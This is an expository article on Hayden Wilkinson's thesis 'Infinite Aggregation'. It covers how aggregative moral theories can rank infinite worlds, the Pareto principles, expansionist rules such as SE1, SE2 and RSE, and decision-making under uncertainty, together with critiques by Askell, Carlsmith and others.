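# Hayden Wilkinson's "Infinite Aggregation": comparing worlds that contain infinite value

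## The thesis and the problem of infinite value

Many moral theories compare outcomes by adding up the good in them. On these theories, saving five lives is better than saving one because it leaves more good in the world. This method works as long as the totals are finite. But if the universe goes on forever, in space or in time, and contains infinitely many lives worth living, the total is infinite whatever anyone does, and comparing totals no longer tells us which outcome is better. Philosophers call the study of this problem infinite ethics. In his doctoral thesis, *Infinite aggregation* (2021), the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson tries to solve the problem.

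Wilkinson wrote the thesis at the Australian National University between 2017 and 2021. His curriculum vitae lists Alan Hájek as chair of his supervisory panel, which also included Frank Jackson and Christian Tarsney. He spent parts of the doctorate at Princeton and at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and now lectures at the University of Western Australia.

In the thesis, Wilkinson defends what he calls minimally aggregative views, on which we should bring about the outcome with more total value when nothing else is at stake. Several philosophers have argued that all such views have absurd implications for what we should do if the universe is infinite, or even has a remote chance of being infinite, and that we should therefore abandon them. Wilkinson's goal, according to the abstract, is "to demonstrate that we need not abandon minimally aggregative theories". He proposes a way to extend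 these theories that, he says, yields plausible judgements in a range of realistic cases. He developed the arguments in detail in journal papers during and after his doctorate.

### One life or five

Suppose you can save either one stranger from death or five others. You have made no promises to any of them, and no one's rights are at risk. Each person counts for 1 if they live out their life and 0 if they die now. In a finite world, saving the five yields four more units of value than saving the one. But suppose there are also infinitely many people elsewhere in the universe who have good lives whichever rescue you choose. The total value is then infinite either way. Using a bigger number system doesn't help. In the arithmetic of infinite cardinals, for example, adding four to an infinite number gives the same number. A theory that ranks outcomes only by their total value therefore gives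 you no reason to save the five.

Amanda Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, traces the same problem to Krister Segerberg's example of a firm that lasts forever. One policy earns the firm 1 a year and another earns 1,000,000 a year. Both sums diverge to infinity, so a board that compared only the sums would have to call the policies equally good, which no reasonable board would do.

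Wilkinson argues that this problem extends well beyond utilitarianism. Someone may believe in rights, special duties to family, and a limit on how much we are morally required to do, and still think that in a simple rescue case we should save the larger number of lives. That person holds a minimally aggregative view, and in an infinite universe their reason for saving the five (that it produces more good) is false as it stands.

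Wilkinson thinks the universe is probably infinite, and he draws on two physical theories. In the flat-lambda model, a widely accepted description of cosmic expansion, the universe tends towards a stable state and then stays in it forever. In inflationary cosmology, the world is spatially infinite and contains infinitely many "bubble" universes beyond our horizon. Both theories predict infinitely many instances of any small valuable event, such as a brain enjoying a moment of pleasure. *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* likewise concludes that infinitely many galaxies will arise in the future, whether from chance fluctuations or from new cosmic inflations.

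Askell is slightly more cautious. Satellite measurements strongly suggest that the observable universe has zero curvature, which fits an infinite universe, but a universe with zero curvature can still be finite if space has an unusual topology. She finds the evidence from inflation more compelling. All of this extrapolates from models well beyond what we can observe. Still, the objection to aggregative views requires much less than certainty, since a theory that weighs outcomes by their probability must include even a small chance of an infinite total. The objection also holds even though we can't affect most of these distant people, because they still count in both totals.

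### What a ranking of infinite worlds should satisfy

Wilkinson, like almost everyone who works on the problem, compares worlds by the values at matching locations rather than by their totals. A location is whatever the comparison attaches value to, such as a person or a position in space and time. Each location *l* has a finite local value *V*(*l*).

To match persons across outcomes, Wilkinson defers to whichever theory of personal identity is correct. To match positions, he uses the fact that no action changes the past, so any two outcomes of a single choice share a history. A future position is the same in both outcomes if it lies at the same distances from the same four past points. For example, the position one metre in front of you, one second from now, is the same whatever you decide.

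He then asks a ranking to satisfy two principles:

- **Pareto.** Take two worlds with the same locations. If *V*₁(*l*) ≥ *V*₂(*l*) at every location, the first world is at least as good as the second. If also *V*₁(*l*) > *V*₂(*l*) at some location, the first world is better.
- **Finite Anonymity.** If two worlds differ only because two locations have exchanged values, the worlds are equally good. Repeating the exchange extends this to any finite number of locations, though not to infinitely many.

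Together with transitivity (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), these principles are enough to settle the rescue case. Let *a* be the lone stranger and *b* to *f* the five others. If we start with the world in which only *a* survives and exchange the values of *a* and *b*, we get a world in which only *b* survives. By Finite Anonymity, the two worlds are exactly as good as each other. In the world in which all five survive, *b* does as well as in this second world, *c* to *f* do better, and no one does worse, because *a* dies in both. So by Pareto and transitivity, saving the five is better, and we can show this without calculating the total value of any world.

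The hard cases are choices that affect infinitely many locations. For these, the economists William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) proved that nobody can explicitly construct a ranking of worlds that is transitive, satisfies Pareto and Finite Anonymity, and is complete, meaning that it compares every pair of worlds. Lauwers showed that this holds even if every local value is 0 or 1. Lars-Gunnar Svensson had shown in 1980 that such rankings exist, but they are of little use as moral rules if nobody can state them.

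Wilkinson responds by giving up completeness. He allows that some pairs of worlds may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. But he still requires what he calls minimal completeness, which means that for every decision that a real agent will actually face, the ranking must compare the worlds that the available actions would produce. A ranking can acceptably fail to compare artificially constructed worlds with no common history, but failing to compare the results of what someone could do this afternoon would be a serious flaw. No one can prove that a ranking meets this condition, but one can show that a ranking fails it, and much of Wilkinson's case against rival views consists of showing that they fail.

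Wilkinson could have avoided these problems by discounting, as economists often do. Discounting gives value less weight the further it is from the agent, and a steep enough discount makes an infinite sum finite. But it violates Finite Anonymity. Swapping a neighbour's large benefit with a distant stranger's small one lowers the discounted total, even though two people still receive the same two benefits. Wilkinson regards this as indefensible favouritism, and in a talk on infinite worlds he called it "morally kind of awful". He concedes that if aggregative views can't be repaired, their failure would be an argument for discounting, or for theories that give no weight to certain possible future people.

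### Persons or positions

Pareto, as stated, doesn't specify what the locations are. This makes no difference in a finite world, but in an infinite world Pareto over persons can conflict with Pareto over positions. Wilkinson illustrates the conflict with a case called The Shuffle, which is based on examples by James Cain.

You are hosting a line dance for infinitely many people, who stand in single file. You must choose between two dances, in which some places in the line are more pleasant than others. Each entry in the table gives a dancer's number and, in brackets, the value that dancer gets.

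| Place in line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dance | 1 (1) | 2 (0) | 3 (1) | 4 (0) | 5 (1) | 6 (0) | 7 (1) | 8 (0) | 9 (1) |
| Second dance | 1 (1) | 2 (0) | 4 (0) | 6 (0) | 3 (1) | 8 (0) | 10 (0) | 12 (0) | 5 (1) |

In the table, places 3, 7, 11 and so on have value 1 in the first dance and 0 in the second, and no place has a higher value in the second. So the first dance is better according to Pareto over positions. But every odd-numbered dancer gets 1 in both dances, and every even-numbered dancer gets 0 in both. The second dance only spreads the happy dancers out and moves the unhappy ones closer together. The two dances are therefore equally good according to Pareto over persons, and no consistent ranking can satisfy both principles.

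Most people probably sympathize with the dancers, and Wilkinson admits that, as a person himself, he wouldn't mind being in the second dance. Askell gives examples in which the case for persons is even stronger. Suppose one policy produces 3 units of wellbeing in every future generation and another produces 2. The same infinitely many people will exist under either policy, but the first puts three people in each generation, with 1 unit each, and the second puts one person in each generation, with 2 units each. The second policy is therefore worse for every generation, but it gives every person twice as much wellbeing.

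Another of her examples compares two infinite archipelagos, Balmy and Blustery, with four people on each island. Three of the four are happy in Balmy, and only one is in Blustery. Balmy looks far better, but the same people live in both worlds, arranged differently. Askell compares each person's wellbeing in the two worlds and finds that infinitely many people are happier in Blustery and nobody is happier in Balmy. She takes this to refute any view on which Balmy is better. "Ethics is concerned with the wellbeing of people," she writes, and how that wellbeing is arranged across space and time is a poor reason to override it.

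### Firing Line

Wilkinson argues that Pareto over persons, though appealing, leaves us unable to compare outcomes that plainly differ. His main example is Firing Line. Infinitely many people stand in a line that stretches away from you. Either every second person dies or every fifth person dies, and the survivors all have equally pleasant lives. Surely it is worse if every second person dies.

Wilkinson adapts Askell's work to argue that Pareto over persons forbids this verdict. The argument relies on transitivity and two further assumptions. The first is that the ranking is qualitative, meaning that it must treat two pairs of worlds alike if the pairs differ only in which individuals fill which roles. It would be odd if an outcome were better only because it contained Obama rather than someone exactly like him. The second is that people could have stood elsewhere in the line and still been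 the same people.

Let W1 be the world in which every second person dies and W2 the world in which every fifth person dies. Let W3 and W4 be two more worlds containing the same people.

| People | W1 | W2 | W3 | W4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7, 9, 11… | live | live | live | live |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 12… | die | live | live | die |
| 5, 25, 45… | live | die | die | live |
| 15, 35, 55… | live | die | live | die |
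| 10, 20, 30… | die | die | die | die |

Everyone fares the same in W3 as in W2, except that persons 15, 35, 55 and so on now live, so W3 is better than W2 by Pareto over persons. Everyone fares the same in W4 as in W1, except that those people now die, so W1 is better than W4.

The next step is to rearrange the people in W3 and W4. Infinitely many people die only in W3 (numbers 5, 25, 45…), enough to fill every place in the line where, in the original pair, someone dies only in W1. Likewise, the people who die only in W4 can fill every place where someone originally dies only in W2. Everyone else stays put. W3 then looks exactly like W1, with a death at every second place, and W4 looks exactly like W2. Since the ranking is qualitative, it must rank W3 against W4 as it ranks W1 against W2.

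Suppose, then, that W2 is at least as good as W1. It follows that W4 is at least as good as W3. But W1 is better than W4, and W3 is better than W2, which gives a circle:

W2 is at least as good as W1, W1 is better than W4, W4 is at least as good as W3, and W3 is better than W2.

By transitivity, W2 is better than itself, which is absurd. So W2 is not at least as good as W1. If W1 were at least as good as W2, a similar construction, making infinitely many people worse off than in W2 and better off than in W1, would lead to a similar contradiction. Neither world is at least as good as the other, so they are incomparable rather than equally good.

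The worlds remain incomparable even when the fractions are far apart, for example if we substitute every ninety-ninth person for every fifth. Wilkinson argues that the problem also arises outside cases as strange as an infinite queue, because we face a roughly analogous choice whenever our actions benefit one infinite set of future people or another. A ranking that satisfies Pareto over persons would then fail to rank the options in a great many real decisions, and so would violate minimal completeness.

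Askell and Wilkinson agree about what follows from the premises but disagree about which of them to drop. Askell considers giving up each one, finds every option highly undesirable, and concludes that most infinite worlds are incomparable. She also argues that this incomparability creates serious puzzles about permissible action for consequentialists and non-consequentialists alike. Wilkinson thinks such widespread incomparability is the worse result, and gives up Pareto over persons. His position depends a good deal on his demand that a moral theory give some guidance in every real choice. A reader who doubts that demand can accept every step of the Firing Line argument and still side with Askell.

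Wilkinson rejects Pareto over persons, but his ranking agrees with it whenever only finitely many people occupy different positions in the two worlds. This makes the rejection less of a problem in theory, though perhaps not in practice, since he also holds that everyday actions keep changing who lives, and where, forever.

### Is it impartial to count positions?

Aggregative views owe much of their appeal to impartiality, the idea that it should make no difference who receives a benefit or where they are. A ranking that prefers one arrangement of the same happy and unhappy people to another seems to abandon that idea. Michelle Hutchinson, who responded to Wilkinson's talk, thought widespread incomparability was a strong reason to let positions count, but she still found it very strange that the timing of value should matter.

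Wilkinson replies that impartiality requires indifference between benefiting two groups only when the groups are the same size and receive the same benefits. Finite Anonymity already guarantees this indifference for finite groups, but what impartiality requires for infinite groups depends on what "the same size" means.

Mathematicians usually compare the sizes of sets by cardinality, on which two sets are equally large if their members can be paired one to one. By that measure, the odd-numbered places in a line are as numerous as places 1, 5, 9 and so on. Now consider two worlds in which the same people occupy the same places. In the first, everyone at an odd-numbered place gets 1 and the rest get 0. In the second, only the people at places 1, 5, 9 and so on get 1. The people at places 3, 7, 11 and so on are worse off in the second world and no one is better off, so the first world is better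 according to both versions of Pareto. But if impartiality measured groups by cardinality, the two worlds would be equally good. Anyone who wants to keep Pareto in any form, including Askell, therefore has to reject that understanding of impartiality.

Wilkinson argues in his talk that our actions have unpredictable effects on the whole future, so whatever we do, there will be infinitely many people at every level of wellbeing that a human life can reach. If only the cardinal number of people at each level mattered, every outcome would be equally good, and nobody would ever have a reason to save anyone.

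One could instead call a set larger when it contains the other set and more besides. This handles the case in which nobody moves, but it cannot handle Firing Line, where neither group of victims contains the other. Wilkinson therefore turns to density, meaning how often the members of a set turn up as one moves along the line. For a set *A* of places, the density is the limit of

(number of members of *A* among the first *n* places) ÷ *n*

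as *n* grows without bound. Every second place has density 1/2 and every fifth has density 1/5, so more places lose someone if every second person dies. Density requires a fixed order, which positions have and people lack. Rearrange the people in a line and the density of a given group of them may change, although its membership has not, and Wilkinson takes this as a reason to measure sets of positions.

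This is an effective answer to the charge that Wilkinson's view is partial by definition. Anyone who insists on indifference to infinite rearrangements is assuming that cardinality is the right measure of size, and needs to argue for that assumption. The answer is less effective against Askell, who can grant that happy places are denser in Balmy than in Blustery and still point out that Balmy is better for no one. Density gives Wilkinson a coherent sense in which Balmy contains more happiness, but it doesn't show that we should care about that sense. To show that, he has to rely on how much worse the alternative is.

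Rejecting Pareto over persons is also not enough to give Wilkinson the verdict he wants in Firing Line. Pareto over positions does not rank the outcomes there either, because the fifth place in the line has more value if every second person dies, while the second place has less. To weigh these gains against these losses, he needs a further rule, and he builds one by adding up value outward from a point in space and time.

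## Comparing infinite worlds by adding value outward from a point

Wilkinson's rule develops an idea that the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan published in 1997. To compare two infinite worlds, they add up the value in a finite region of each, then keep widening the region evenly on all sides and adding again. One world is better if, whichever region they start with, its total is higher from some stage onwards. Philosophers call this approach expansionism.

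One of Vallentyne and Kagan's examples shows the appeal of adding value outward from a point. In the first world, an endless row of people live happy lives today and nobody lives after that. In the second, nobody lives today, but every day from tomorrow onwards has its own endless row of happy people. Both totals are infinite. But within a distance *r* of any starting point, the number of happy lives grows roughly in proportion to *r* in the first world and to *r*² in the second, so beyond some distance the second world always has more.

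Vallentyne and Kagan left open what the locations of value are. In principle, one could add up value in order of people's height, starting with everyone between 169 and 171 cm and widening the range. In the journal article *Infinite aggregation*, which shares its main title with the thesis, Wilkinson argues that this would fail in an infinite universe because infinitely many people have heights in the first range, so the first sum is already infinite. But a finite region of space and time can plausibly hold only a finite amount of pleasure, or of anything else that matters morally, so he expands through space and time instead.

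### The first rule, SE1

Pick a starting point *P*, meaning a place at a particular moment. The distance *d* from *P* to another position combines distance in space and distance in time as Pythagoras' theorem would: *d*² = Δ*x*² + Δ*t*². Now let *D*(*r*) be the first world's lead over the second within distance *r* of *P*:

*D*(*r*) = the sum of *V*₁(*x*) − *V*₂(*x*) over all positions *x* within distance *r* of *P*.

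Wilkinson's first rule, SE1, has two parts:

- The first world is better if, for every starting point *P*, there is some distance beyond which *D*(*r*) is always greater than 0.
- The worlds are equally good if, for every *P*, there is some distance beyond which *D*(*r*) is always exactly 0.

The ranking has to be the same from every starting point. Otherwise, as Wilkinson explains in his talk, two people on opposite sides of a room could get opposite rankings of the same two outcomes.

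SE1 handles the rescue case easily. The infinitely many people whose lives are the same either way cancel out, so once the region includes all six strangers, saving the five is ahead by 4 and stays so however much further the region expands.

It also ranks a version of Firing Line, the case that Pareto over persons left unranked. In this version, an endless line of people is spread out over time, and each person has value 0 if they suffer some harm and 1 if they don't. The harm affects every second person in the first world and every fifth person in the second. Of the first 100 people, 50 escape harm in the first world and 80 in the second, so the second world leads by 30. After 1,000 people, it leads by 300. Starting from a different point may delay this lead but can't prevent it, so the second world is better.

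### Christmas and Public Holiday

SE1 can compare two worlds only if one world's total eventually stays higher than the other's, or the two totals stay equal. Wilkinson gives some fairly ordinary cases in which neither happens.

In the Christmas case, a family celebrates at the same house every year, forever, and each celebration produces one unit of joy. One generation could move the family to another house, where every later Christmas would take place on the same date and be just as joyful. Surely the move makes the world neither better nor worse. If we add value outward from the old house, we count each Christmas there slightly before the same year's Christmas at the new house. The total for the world with the move, minus the total for the world without it, therefore alternates between −1 and 0 forever. If we start from the new house, the difference alternates between +1 and 0. SE1 therefore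 can't rank the two worlds, even if the family moves by only a millimetre.

In Public Holiday, a queen learns that her kingdom will last forever and founds a yearly festival. She can choose between two dates half a year apart. Each festival is worth 1, except that the first is worth 1.01 if she chooses the later date, because waiting makes it slightly more enjoyable. The table shows how the later date compares with the earlier one, counting from the first possible festival.

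| Years from start | Change in value | Lead of the later date | Lead × time until next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | +1.01 | +0.01 | +0.005 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.99 | −0.495 |
| 1.5 | +1 | +0.01 | +0.005 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.99 | −0.495 |

The lead keeps changing sign, so SE1 gives no ranking here either. When the later date is ahead, it leads by only a hundredth of a unit, but half the time it is behind by almost a whole unit.

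### The second rule, SE2

Wilkinson's stronger rule, SE2, takes account of how large each lead is and how long it lasts. If we plot the two worlds' running totals against distance from *P*, SE2 adds up the area between the two curves, counting it as positive where the first world leads and negative where the second does. Let *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on be the distances at which the lead changes. The area is then

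(*r*₂ − *r*₁) × *D*(*r*₁) + (*r*₃ − *r*₂) × *D*(*r*₂) + (*r*₄ − *r*₃) × *D*(*r*₃) + …

The first world is better if this sum grows towards +∞ from every starting point. The worlds are equally good if the sum always stays within finite bounds.

The last column of the table gives the area for Public Holiday. After the first year, each year adds −0.495 + 0.005 = −0.49, so the area is about −49 after a century and falls without limit. The same happens from any other starting point, so the earlier date is better.

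This result is strange because no festival is ever cancelled. Wilkinson defends it by imagining a delay of a full year. The only differences would then be one missing festival at the start and an extra 0.01 at the next, which is clearly worse. If a full year's delay makes the world worse, he argues, it makes sense that half a year's delay does too. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), a paper on infinite sums, supports him with a related argument. Delaying a stream of benefits worth 1, 2, 3 and so on by one period gives 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is the same as taking one unit away from every period. Anyone who accepts Pareto over times must therefore count this delay as a loss.

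### Does SE2 make the two Christmases equal?

In *Infinite aggregation*, Wilkinson says that SE2 also gives the right answer in the Christmas case. The gap between reaching one house's celebration and reaching the other's gets shorter every year, and he mistakenly says that it shrinks fast enough for the total to be finite.

Suppose the new house is at distance *d* from the old one, and we start from the old house at time 0. The Christmas in year *t* is at distance *t* if the family stays and √(*t*² + *d*²) if it moves. The gap is

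√(*t*² + *d*²) − *t* ≈ *d*²/2*t*.

Adding these gaps over all years gives roughly *d*²/2 times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, a series that grows very slowly but without limit. If *d* = 1, the gaps add up to about 1.4 after ten years and 2.5 after a hundred, and each further tenfold increase in years adds about 1.15. The area therefore goes to −∞ when measured from the old house, which counts against moving, and to +∞ when measured from the new house, which counts in favour. Only starting points equally far from both houses give a bounded area. Because different starting points can give opposite results, SE2 doesn't rank the worlds at all.

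Wilkinson's later paper on relativity restates SE2 and still relies on it. A fairly simple repair for this case is to divide the area by the distance covered so far. In Christmas the result tends to 0 from every starting point, because the area grows so slowly, and in Public Holiday it tends to −0.49. A rule based on this average would therefore rank the Christmases as equal and still rank the earlier holiday higher. It wouldn't solve the next problem, which is much more serious.

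### Chaotic effects

In Writing or Netflix, Rita can spend the next hour finishing an ethics paper or watching television. If she finishes the paper, a policymaker will read it and increase aid funding, saving *k* people from painful deaths. But either choice will also alter countless later events in ways nobody can predict.

Real choices are like this too. If you delay someone by a second on their way home to conceive a child, a different child will probably be born, and that child will go on to affect others. Wilkinson argues in his talk that moving even one human body causes a slight change in the gravitational pull between the Earth and other planets. He estimates that such a change typically shifts the Earth by about a metre after 170 million years and by a billion kilometres after 300 million.

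Wilkinson models Rita's choice as an initial gain of *k* followed by an endless series of random gains and losses. These are independent, follow the same probability distribution, and are as likely to be positive as negative. The running total is then a symmetric random walk, which with probability 1 returns to zero infinitely many times, however large *k* is. Neither world's total stays ahead, so SE1 doesn't determine whether saving the *k* people made the world better.

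Wilkinson claims that, according to SE2, one of the two worlds must be strictly better. He notes that as the walk goes on, the probability that the area lies between any two fixed bounds falls towards zero, and he concludes that the area is certain to go to either +∞ or −∞. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a quantity can keep growing in size while repeatedly changing sign.

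The area under a random walk does this. Suppose the steps have a standard deviation of 1 and Rita saves 1,000 people. After *m* steps, her initial lead has added 1,000 × *m* to the area. The random steps have added an amount that is as likely to be negative as positive, with a standard deviation of about *m*^1.5/√3. This standard deviation grows faster than the lead's contribution and equals it after about 3 million steps. After 300 million steps, the area has about a 46 per cent chance of being negative.

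The same reasoning applies at any later stage. However large the area and the lead have become, future steps will eventually outweigh them, and the area will again be about equally likely to be positive or negative. This happens infinitely often, so with probability 1 the area keeps swinging between positive and negative by larger and larger amounts, and never settles on +∞ or −∞. SE2 therefore can't rank Rita's outcomes either. Dividing by distance doesn't help, because the average also swings back and forth.

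This is a serious failure under Wilkinson's own standard of minimal completeness. He argues that nearly everything we do has chaotic effects. If he's right, SE2 leaves most real outcomes unranked, which is the same fault he finds in Pareto over persons.

Wilkinson's *Chaos, add infinitum* also addresses this problem. According to its abstract, existing proposals can't compare outcomes that are infinite and differ by chaotic effects, but we can overcome this if we accept "some peculiar implications about how aggregation works". In his talk on the same problem, Wilkinson proposes the area rule, and the peculiar implication is that it matters where value is located, which he already accepts in Firing Line. But this solution relies on the same claim that the area is sure to diverge one way or the other, so it fails for the same reason.

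### Relativity

SE1 and SE2 both use distance in time, but according to modern physics, how far apart in time two events are depends on how fast the observer is moving. In his 2022 paper *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, Wilkinson shows that this undermines both rules.

His main example is Erid, a planet whose civilization lasts forever, with happy people born at regular intervals. If you visit, your spacecraft will set the planet drifting very slightly. Nobody will be better or worse off, so the outcomes of visiting and not visiting should be equally good.

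Suppose one person is born each year on a planet that either stays put or drifts at a tenth of the speed of light. Even without Einstein's physics, a birth *t* years from now is at distance *t* if the planet stays put and about 1.005*t* if it drifts. A region of radius 1,000 contains 1,000 births in the first case and about 995 in the second. The shortfall grows with the radius, so SE1 ranks the drifting planet as worse. But the inhabitants of the drifting planet could equally well regard themselves as at rest, since no experiment can show that they are really the ones moving. If they drew the regions from their own point of view, they would get the opposite ranking.

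Special relativity makes this worse, because moving observers also disagree about durations and about which events are simultaneous. At a relative speed of four-fifths of the speed of light, each observer finds that the other's clock takes about 1.67 seconds to tick off one second. If the ranking depended on the speed of the person judging, you could make an outcome better just by speeding up, which Wilkinson finds absurd. The rule could instead require observers at all speeds to agree, but then it couldn't rank the Erid outcomes at all.

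A better option is to measure distance by the spacetime interval, on which all observers agree: *s*² = Δ*x*² − Δ*t*², with space and time in matching units. But the region within a given interval of a point extends infinitely far along the paths that light would take from that point, so it can contain infinite value, which brings back the original problem.

Wilkinson avoids this problem by noting that an agent can affect only events that a signal from them could reach without exceeding the speed of light. If we start from a point in the agent's past, each region contains only a finite part of what the agent can affect. Everything else is the same in both outcomes and cancels out. His modified rule, RSE (relativistic spatiotemporal expansionism), also requires less agreement among starting points. One world is better if at least one starting point gives it a permanent, finite lead and no starting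 point gives the other world such a lead. The worlds are equally good if some starting point leaves them permanently level and none puts either one permanently ahead. By this rule, the two Erid outcomes are equally good.

RSE also gives the right verdict in the Christmas case. If we start midway between the houses, the two celebrations of each year cancel out at once, and no other starting point puts either world permanently ahead. But Wilkinson concedes in a note that RSE sometimes violates transitivity, and he suggests modifying it along the lines of SE2. If that means using areas, starting from the old house and starting from the new house will again give different verdicts, so he would need a different fix.

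In general relativity, where matter curves spacetime, he thinks a version of RSE will probably work in most realistic spacetimes, but he hasn't proved it. He sets aside exotic spacetimes in which a path through time can loop back on itself. Other approaches haven't got further. *Evaluating the Infinite* gives infinite sums precise values, but applying its method to space requires a privileged starting point, and it leaves relativity for future work.

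### Moving planets closer together

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that expansionism ranks worlds by the wrong thing, namely how closely value is packed together. Imagine an endless line of planets, each a utopia, that will never have contact with one another. Expansionism implies that it would be extremely good to pull them all an inch closer together. If they start 1,000 units apart and end up 999 apart, a stretch of a million units contains 1,001 utopias instead of 1,000. Over a long enough stretch, the extra utopias outnumber any finite number of dystopias. So expansionism implies that we should create a billion dystopias, if necessary, to move the planets. The people in the dystopias would suffer terribly, and nobody on the planets would notice the move.

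The best reply is probably one from a reader of Carlsmith's essay. If the planets move until they are half as far apart, the result looks exactly as if every planet had stayed where it was and a new utopia had been added in each gap. Adding infinitely many utopias seems like a great improvement. Our sense that moving things around doesn't matter comes from finite cases, where it can't change how many there are in total or how densely they fill the world as a whole, but moving infinitely many planets can change these.

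Carlsmith can answer that the two histories still differ in who benefits. Adding utopias gives new people good lives, while moving planets benefits no one. But a ranking that reflects this difference would have to track persons rather than positions, and Wilkinson uses Firing Line to argue that this leaves worlds incomparable in almost every case.

Carlsmith also objects that expansionism leaves too many worlds unranked. One example compares an empty world with a line that has a value of −1 at every place left of the middle, 100 in the middle, and 1 at every place to the right. The running total stays negative if we start more than fifty places to the left of the middle, but stays positive if we start at the middle. Carlsmith admits that we may have no clear intuition about this case, and Wilkinson could set it aside as artificial.

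Carlsmith is more worried about worlds whose positions in space and time have no natural match, such as a spatially finite world that lasts forever and a spatially infinite one that lasts a day. Wilkinson replies to such examples that the outcomes of a real choice share a past, which lets us match their positions. But Carlsmith thinks we should give some probability to living in one of several very different spacetimes, or to someday being able to create new universes, and a shared past may not let us match positions in those cases.

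Expansionism gives odd verdicts about planets and holidays, and the reason to accept them is that it offers guidance where Pareto over persons offers none. That reason is weak as long as neither SE1 nor SE2 can rank the outcomes of ordinary, chaotic choices. But Rita doesn't know how the random effects of her choice will turn out. She may not need to rank the final outcomes if she can compare her options by the probabilities of their possible outcomes.

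## Choosing between options with uncertain infinite outcomes

Like everyone else, Rita has to choose before she knows which infinite world will result. The usual advice is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Calculating this requires a number for each outcome, but most rankings of infinite worlds provide only an order.

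Meacham, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, explains why ranking outcomes isn't enough. Suppose outcome A is better than B, and B is better than C. You can have B for sure or an even chance of A or C. You should gamble if A is vastly better than B and C only slightly worse, but not if A is only slightly better and C vastly worse, even though the ranking is the same in both cases. Nick Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) makes the same objection to expansionism, which wouldn't measure how much better one world is than another even if it ranked every pair.

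Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, tries to extend expected value reasoning to infinite worlds. He uses "lottery" for an option described by the probabilities of the worlds it may produce. He wants a method that works with almost any ranking of worlds, so he assumes only a weak principle that nearly all such rankings satisfy.

### Additivity

The principle is Additivity. Take two worlds with the same locations, subtract the second world's value from the first's at each location, and add up the differences. The first world is at least as good as the second if

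Σ (*V*₁(*l*) − *V*₂(*l*)) ≥ 0

in whatever order we add the terms. The sum may also be +∞, provided that every order gives +∞. Additivity gives the right verdict in the rescue case, but it doesn't rank the worlds in Firing Line, where the gains and the losses are both infinite and the result depends on the order.

Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne showed in 2004 that a transitive ranking satisfies Additivity if it satisfies three principles:

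- **Pareto**, over whatever the locations are.
- **Separability of Value.** Adding the same local values to both worlds doesn't change how they compare.
- **Finite Sum.** If both worlds have finite totals, the one with the larger total is better, and equal totals make them equally good.

The argument uses a world *D*, whose local values are the first world's values minus the second's. If *D*'s total is finite and at least zero, Finite Sum implies that *D* is at least as good as a world with 0 everywhere. Adding the second world's values to both turns *D* into the first world and the world of zeros into the second. By Separability, the ranking stays the same, so the first world is at least as good as the second. If *D*'s total is +∞, we can lower some of its positive values until the total is finite but still positive, and by Pareto, *D* is better than this lowered world.

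### Local Expectations

Frank Arntzenius and Meacham avoid totals by taking the expected value at each location separately, an idea Bostrom describes but doesn't endorse. Wilkinson calls this rule Local Expectations. We list an option's expected value at every location, treat the list as a world, and rank the options by ranking these "expected worlds". In Wilkinson's example, one option guarantees a particular world, and the other gives an even chance of value 2 at every location or value 0 at every location.

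| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure world | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Lottery, probability 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | … |
| Lottery, probability 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| Lottery's expected value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

The lottery's expected value is at least as high at every location and higher at every second location, so by Pareto the lottery is better.

The rule also settles Rita's choice. The random effects cancel out in the expected value at each location, which leaves only the *k* lives that her paper would save. Writing is therefore better by *k*, and she can work this out without ranking the final outcomes.

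### Egregious Energy

Wilkinson rejects Local Expectations because of a case he calls Egregious Energy. A new energy source would improve many lives for a limited time. The longer it takes to start working, the more people it would benefit. But it would also cause pollution that harms people forever, though less and less over time. The same people will exist in the same places whether or not we use it. If we don't, everyone gets a baseline value of 0. If we do, the possible outcomes are as follows, where each entry is the value at every location in that group.

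| Probability | Location 1 | Locations 2–3 | Locations 4–7 | Locations 8–15 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 | … |
| 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Expected value | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | … |

In every row the benefit is finite, but each later group of locations loses 1 in total (two locations lose 1/2 each, four lose 1/4 each, and so on), so the total falls to −∞. Using the energy source is therefore certain to make the world infinitely worse. Yet the expected value at every location is positive. At locations 2 and 3, for example, it is 1/2 × (−1/2) + 1/4 × 2 = 1/4. These expected values add up to 2, so according to Local Expectations, using the energy source is as good as a sure gain of 2.

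This violates two principles of decision theory:

- **Guaranteed Betterness.** If every possible outcome of one option is better than every possible outcome of another, it is the better option.
- **Stochastic Dominance.** Suppose that for every world *W*, one option is at least as likely as another to produce *W* or something at least as good. Then it is at least as good an option, and it is better if it is more likely to do so for some *W*. (Wilkinson applies this only where all the possible outcomes are comparable.)

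Wilkinson finds Guaranteed Betterness undeniable because a decision theory should help us get what we ultimately care about, and someone who adds up value cares about better outcomes. He also points out that we can reverse Local Expectations' verdict by replacing each outcome with an equally good one. In the top row, the gain of 2 exactly offsets the losses at locations 2 to 7, so a world with 0 at the first seven locations and the same losses afterwards is just as good. If we treat every row this way, no location has a positive value in any outcome, so Local Expectations rejects the energy source. This reversal is hard to accept for anyone who thinks options matter only because of the outcomes they lead to.

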